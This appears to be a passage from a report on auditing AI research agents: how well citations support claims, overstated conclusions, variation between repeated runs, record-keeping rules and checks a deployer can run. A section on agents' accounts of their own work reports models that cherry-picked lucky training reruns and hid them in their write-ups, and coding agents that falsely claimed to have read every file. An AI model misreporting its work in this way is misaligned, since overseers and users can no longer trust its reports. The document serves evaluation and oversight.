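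Some recent systems may no longer invent web addresses. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) sent 651 questions to GPT-5.4 nano with web search, 13 times over 11 days ending in October 2026. The model's searches had returned all 22,315 addresses it cited. But an agent may not have read a page that its search returned, and the page may not support the claim it is cited for.

### Pages that exist but do not support the claim

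Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested both kinds of failure on the same reports. They gave 14 models research questions and put three questions to each citation: does the link work, is the page about the same topic as the claim, and does the page support the facts in the claim? A language model answered the last two. These are the results for five of the models:

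| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked and nearly every linked page was relevant, but more than half of its claims failed the support check. Checking only whether the links opened would not have revealed this.

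Some of these failures may come from the scoring. The judge failed any claim it was uncertain about, and a citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it. If an agent wrote two sentences of its own and then one from a web page, with a citation, all three had to match the page. The ranking of the models is therefore probably more reliable than the percentages.

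Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls the agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop in support to information overload. Longer searches may also lead an agent to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the test did not separate the two explanations. Hirsch and colleagues found that many errors in finished reports arise when an agent assembles its notes. Longer searches leave more notes to assemble.

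Measured rates of support also depend on whether a study counts statements or whole answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues in which sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of answers from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support. These figures are compatible, because if each statement independently has a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with five statements is fully supported only about 17% of the time.

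An agent may also have good evidence and not cite it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) split answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok into individual claims and compared them with the cited pages and the other pages returned by the search. Depending on the platform and setting, 14% to 53% of all claims had support only in pages the assistant found but did not cite. An audit of only the cited pages would therefore underestimate how much of an answer the retrieved evidence supports.

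### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

The most recent of these audits, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), examines conclusions that the evidence supports only in part. It extracted the main conclusions from research reports by seven systems. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting passages and another for exceptions and contrary results. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5, where 3 or more meant that it was materially stronger or broader than the evidence allowed.

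| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, on one of four question sets |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| QUEST | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| DR Tulu | 61% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

One report on how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones concluded that protection for important parameters should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although its sources also contained evidence that freezing parameters works.

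The scores are subjective. Two people who scored 73 conclusions gave the same score 58% of the time, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings that a conclusion was materially overstated. The true rates may be considerably lower than those in the table, but the gap between the GPT-5.6 models and Gemini is too large to dismiss.

This is partly because the agents read very little. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. In about two thirds of its reports, each model opened none of the pages it cited.

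Singha Roy and colleagues then gave these two models the full text of the documents they had cited, along with instructions to match the strength of each claim to its evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents alone nor the instructions alone reduced overstatement nearly as much.

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, found a similar effect with a much smaller model and a fixed collection of 1,062 documents. When the model could see 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, support for its cited claims rose from 45% to 58%. With 1,500 characters per source, support was no different when the model was given the papers human experts had cited instead of the ones it had retrieved. An agent can therefore support its claims equally well with the wrong sources, and Chaganti reports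 separately how many of the right ones it cited.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

Research agents increasingly run experiments as well as read about them, and when they do, the evidence for their claims is their own record of what they did. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training language models and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method that it had not seen, and Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, but both models' write-ups implied success.

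The models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol left them out of its own write-up.

Picking the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. Suppose a method has no effect, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the true average. The agent can report that score accurately, and its log will match, but a reader who doesn't know about the other nine runs will wrongly conclude that the method helped.

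The write-ups also described the methods in detail but didn't say that the methods did little or relied on earlier work. Owen and Bye note that these descriptions weren't directly untrue. A support grader could therefore pass them, because it does not penalise omissions.

Coding agents also misreport how much they have read. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files and compared each final report with the record of the run. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four fifths of those, it didn't tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything. In runs with such false claims, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

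Papers written entirely by agents have similar problems. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a December 2026 review that found integrity defects in 114 of 135 such papers.

### Asking the same question again

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent one question about cybersecurity to Google Deep Research ten times on the same day. They compared the reports by their overlap:

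overlap = items in both lists ÷ distinct items in either list

The median overlap between two reports was 0.12 for the organisations, products and other things they named, and just over 0.01 for the web addresses they cited. A typical report cited 79 addresses. Two such reports that shared only two addresses would cite 156 different ones between them, an overlap of 0.013. A user who ran the agent twice would therefore have received almost entirely different sources.

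Other systems vary less, though the studies compare different things. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) ran academic search tools twice with the same setup. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites cited by three search assistants, and *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) repeated searches on Reddit Answers, an assistant that draws on Reddit posts. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers in July 2026 by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity each of 200 questions 50 times from each of two countries.

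| Study | Systems | What was compared | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pykälä and Kaski | Google Deep Research | Cited addresses | 0.01 |
| *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* | Four academic search tools | Sources found | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* | Gemini, SearchGPT, Perplexity | Cited websites | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity | Items listed in the answer | 0.57 to 0.63 |
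| *The Wisdom of the Loudest* | Reddit Answers | Evidence retrieved | 0.60 |

Some of the range arises because two runs that cite different pages of the same website match when websites are compared but not when page addresses are compared. Reddit Answers had a median of 0.60, but repeating a search usually returned either the same evidence or very different evidence.

In the data from Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, two answers to the same question named a different item first 32% of the time. Different sources do not fully explain this variation. When two ChatGPT runs used the same search query and cited the same websites, the similarity of their ranked lists still averaged only 0.82, where 1 means identical. Financial agents can also reach different conclusions from the same data. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) ran agents three times on each dataset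 and asked whether returns were predictable. With three commercial models, all three runs reached the same conclusion for 70% to 85% of the datasets.

A system can also give consistent answers across runs and still disagree completely with another system. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every run. Perplexity never listed it and named the same three sports every time. All these answers may be right, but a user who tested only one system would not have known there were others.

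Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, measured variation in answers, findings and citations separately. They raised the temperature for one part of an agent at one step and kept the other parts deterministic. In nine tests at a temperature of 0.5, two runs gave different answers between 28% and 59% of the time. On a scale where 0 means identical lists and 1 means no overlap, variation was 0.52 to 0.85 for findings and 0.28 to 0.55 for citations. Findings varied more than citations in every test, so even runs that cited similar pages reported different findings.

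The paper concludes that reducing variation can improve quality. Two changes to the agent's design cut average variation by 22% without reducing accuracy. The nine tests don't show a simple relation between variation and accuracy. The test with the most variable answers had the highest accuracy (52%), and the test with the least variable answers tied for the lowest (34%). With so few tests, this pattern may be due to chance.

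Zhai and colleagues scored accuracy. The other two large comparisons, by Pykälä and Kaski and by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, scored only agreement. None of the three checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Someone would have to read the pages to tell whether an overlap of 0.01 means that the web has hundreds of pages supporting the same claims or that the agent attaches loosely related pages to whatever it writes.

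### Why a laboratory correlation may not carry over

Even if a laboratory found that agents with more consistent runs made better-supported claims, a bank or research firm might see a different relation in its own system, for several reasons.

*DR Tulu* (2025) reports that a search engine returned noticeably different results for the same query a short time apart, and that the results diverged further after a week. A careful agent's answers will change with the results, while an agent that answers from memory may give the same answer each time. With a fixed set of documents, the careful agent would look more consistent than it does on the live web, and the relation between consistency and support could even reverse between the two settings.

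Owen and Bye note that new leading models came out between designing their test and finishing the write-up. A provider may also update a model without changing its product name, so that runs from March and June come from different configurations. A correlation measured on the old configuration then has to be measured again on the new one.

Some runs never finish or cite no sources, and studies treat them differently. Suppose an agent answers in seven of ten runs, always the same way, and times out in the other three. Agreement with the most common answer is 100% if the tester drops the unfinished runs and 70% if they count as different answers. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) counted runs that timed out as wrong, while Busch-Geertsema and colleagues excluded 653 failed requests. To compare sources, *Don't Measure Once* (2026) kept only runs with at least one citation, which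 was 75.4% of all runs but only 42.2% of ChatGPT's. These runs are unlikely to be a random sample, because difficult questions cause more timeouts and simple ones often need no search.

The records may also be incomplete. Logging faults can delete tool results, as they did in Khatchadourian's data, and commercial services may never supply them. *What Drives AI Citations?* obtained the full list of search results from OpenAI's interface, but Google's returned only the sources the model had used, and the test could not be repeated on Perplexity. Without the unused results, an auditor can't tell whether an agent ignored contrary evidence.

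Finally, people ask different questions from those in benchmarks. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that questions written by researchers produced more stable answers than questions from existing collections, one of which consists of real conversations with chatbots. Differences between questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, system and country together accounted for less than 5%. Users also word the same request differently. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), minor edits to queries for Google's AI Overviews reduced agreement between the sources by 29% compared with repeating the identical query.

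### What the rules require

Financial and AI rules mostly require organisations to keep records, not to make outputs repeatable. The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically (Article 12). Providers and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Article 15 requires the systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not to produce identical outputs. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes financial fraud detection, so the payment agent may fall outside these rules.

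In the United States, section 501.601 of the sanctions regulations requires a full and accurate record of each transaction they cover, kept for at least ten years. Section 1020.320 of the Bank Secrecy Act regulations requires a bank that files a suspicious activity report to keep the supporting documentation for five years. None of these provisions requires an agent to return the same output on a second run. They also leave the organisation considerable room to decide whether the agent's search results belong in the record, although nobody can check the agent's claims later without them.

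### What a filter for agreement lets through

Suppose a firm produces 10,000 outputs with an agent, and the evidence doesn't support 800 of them. The firm reruns each task and releases an output only if every run returns the same one. If 60% of the unsupported outputs are the same in every run, the firm releases 480 of the 800.

Whether this is useful depends on how often the 9,200 supported outputs repeat. The next table shows the share of released outputs that are unsupported, which is 8% without a filter.

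| Unsupported outputs that repeat | Unsupported outputs released | Share of released outputs, if 90% of supported ones repeat | Share of released outputs, if 60% of supported ones repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 240 | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| 60% | 480 | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 90% | 720 | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| 100% | 800 | 8.8% | 12.7% |

The filter lowers the share of unsupported outputs in the released set only if supported outputs repeat more often than unsupported ones. If both repeat 60% of the time, the firm pays for the extra runs and holds back 4,000 outputs, but the share stays the same. If unsupported outputs repeat more often, perhaps because the agent gives a default answer when it finds nothing, the filter raises the share.

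The 60% figure is invented, and no published study appears to have measured the actual rate in a deployed agent. The estimates of repeated errors from models without tools ranged from 16% to 77%. Those rates would leave between 128 and 616 unsupported outputs in this example.

Disagreement between runs can still help a firm decide what to review first. In the case where 60% of unsupported and 90% of supported outputs repeat, the filter holds back 1,240 outputs, of which 26% are unsupported. Reviewers who start with these will find unsupported outputs at about three times the usual rate, but they will never see the 480 unsupported outputs that passed the filter.

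The filter also requires outputs short enough to be the same across repeated runs. It could work for a decision to dismiss or escalate a payment, but it would hold back almost every long research report, including the well-supported ones. For reports, a firm would have to compare individual claims.

### What a deployer can check instead

The most important step is to save what each tool returned, exactly as the agent received it, together with the time, the model version and the final output. Saving only a page's address isn't enough because the page may change or disappear. A saved copy of the full page can also mislead if the agent saw only a short search excerpt, as GPT-5.6 Luna usually did. A grader who read the whole page might find support for a claim that the agent had guessed. Chaganti gives an example of more complete records, with a frozen and digitally fingerprinted document collection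 and, for each claim, a stored grade that names the judge.

With those records, the firm can check claims from a random sample of outputs, which has to include outputs on which the runs agreed. If the firm in the example checked 400 of its 8,760 released outputs, it would expect to find about 22 unsupported ones, and could estimate the true share of unsupported outputs at roughly 3% to 8%. If it found none, the true share would probably be below 1%. These figures assume that the support grader makes no mistakes, so the firm also needs people to regrade some of the sample, including claims that the grader passed.

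A program can easily check every cited address and compare an agent's statements about its own work with the log. If an agent reports reading all 40 files but the log lists only 25 as opened, the program can detect the discrepancy without judging the content.

Reruns are more informative if the evidence changes. Suppose the bank takes 50 stored alerts that its agent dismissed because of a low match score. It replays each alert twice, first with the original score and then with a score above the threshold. If the agent changes its decision on 2 alerts in the first replay and 38 in the second, altering the score raises the rate of changed decisions from 4% to 76%, or by 72 percentage points. The 12 alerts that the agent still dismissed despite the higher score need investigation. For a research agent, a tester can change a figure in a retrieved page or remove the page, then check whether the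 claim and its citation stay the same.

The replay has to use stored results for every tool, so that the agent cannot search again and find the original score. All these checks assume the tool's data is correct, so the bank still has to make sure separately that the sanctions list is up to date.
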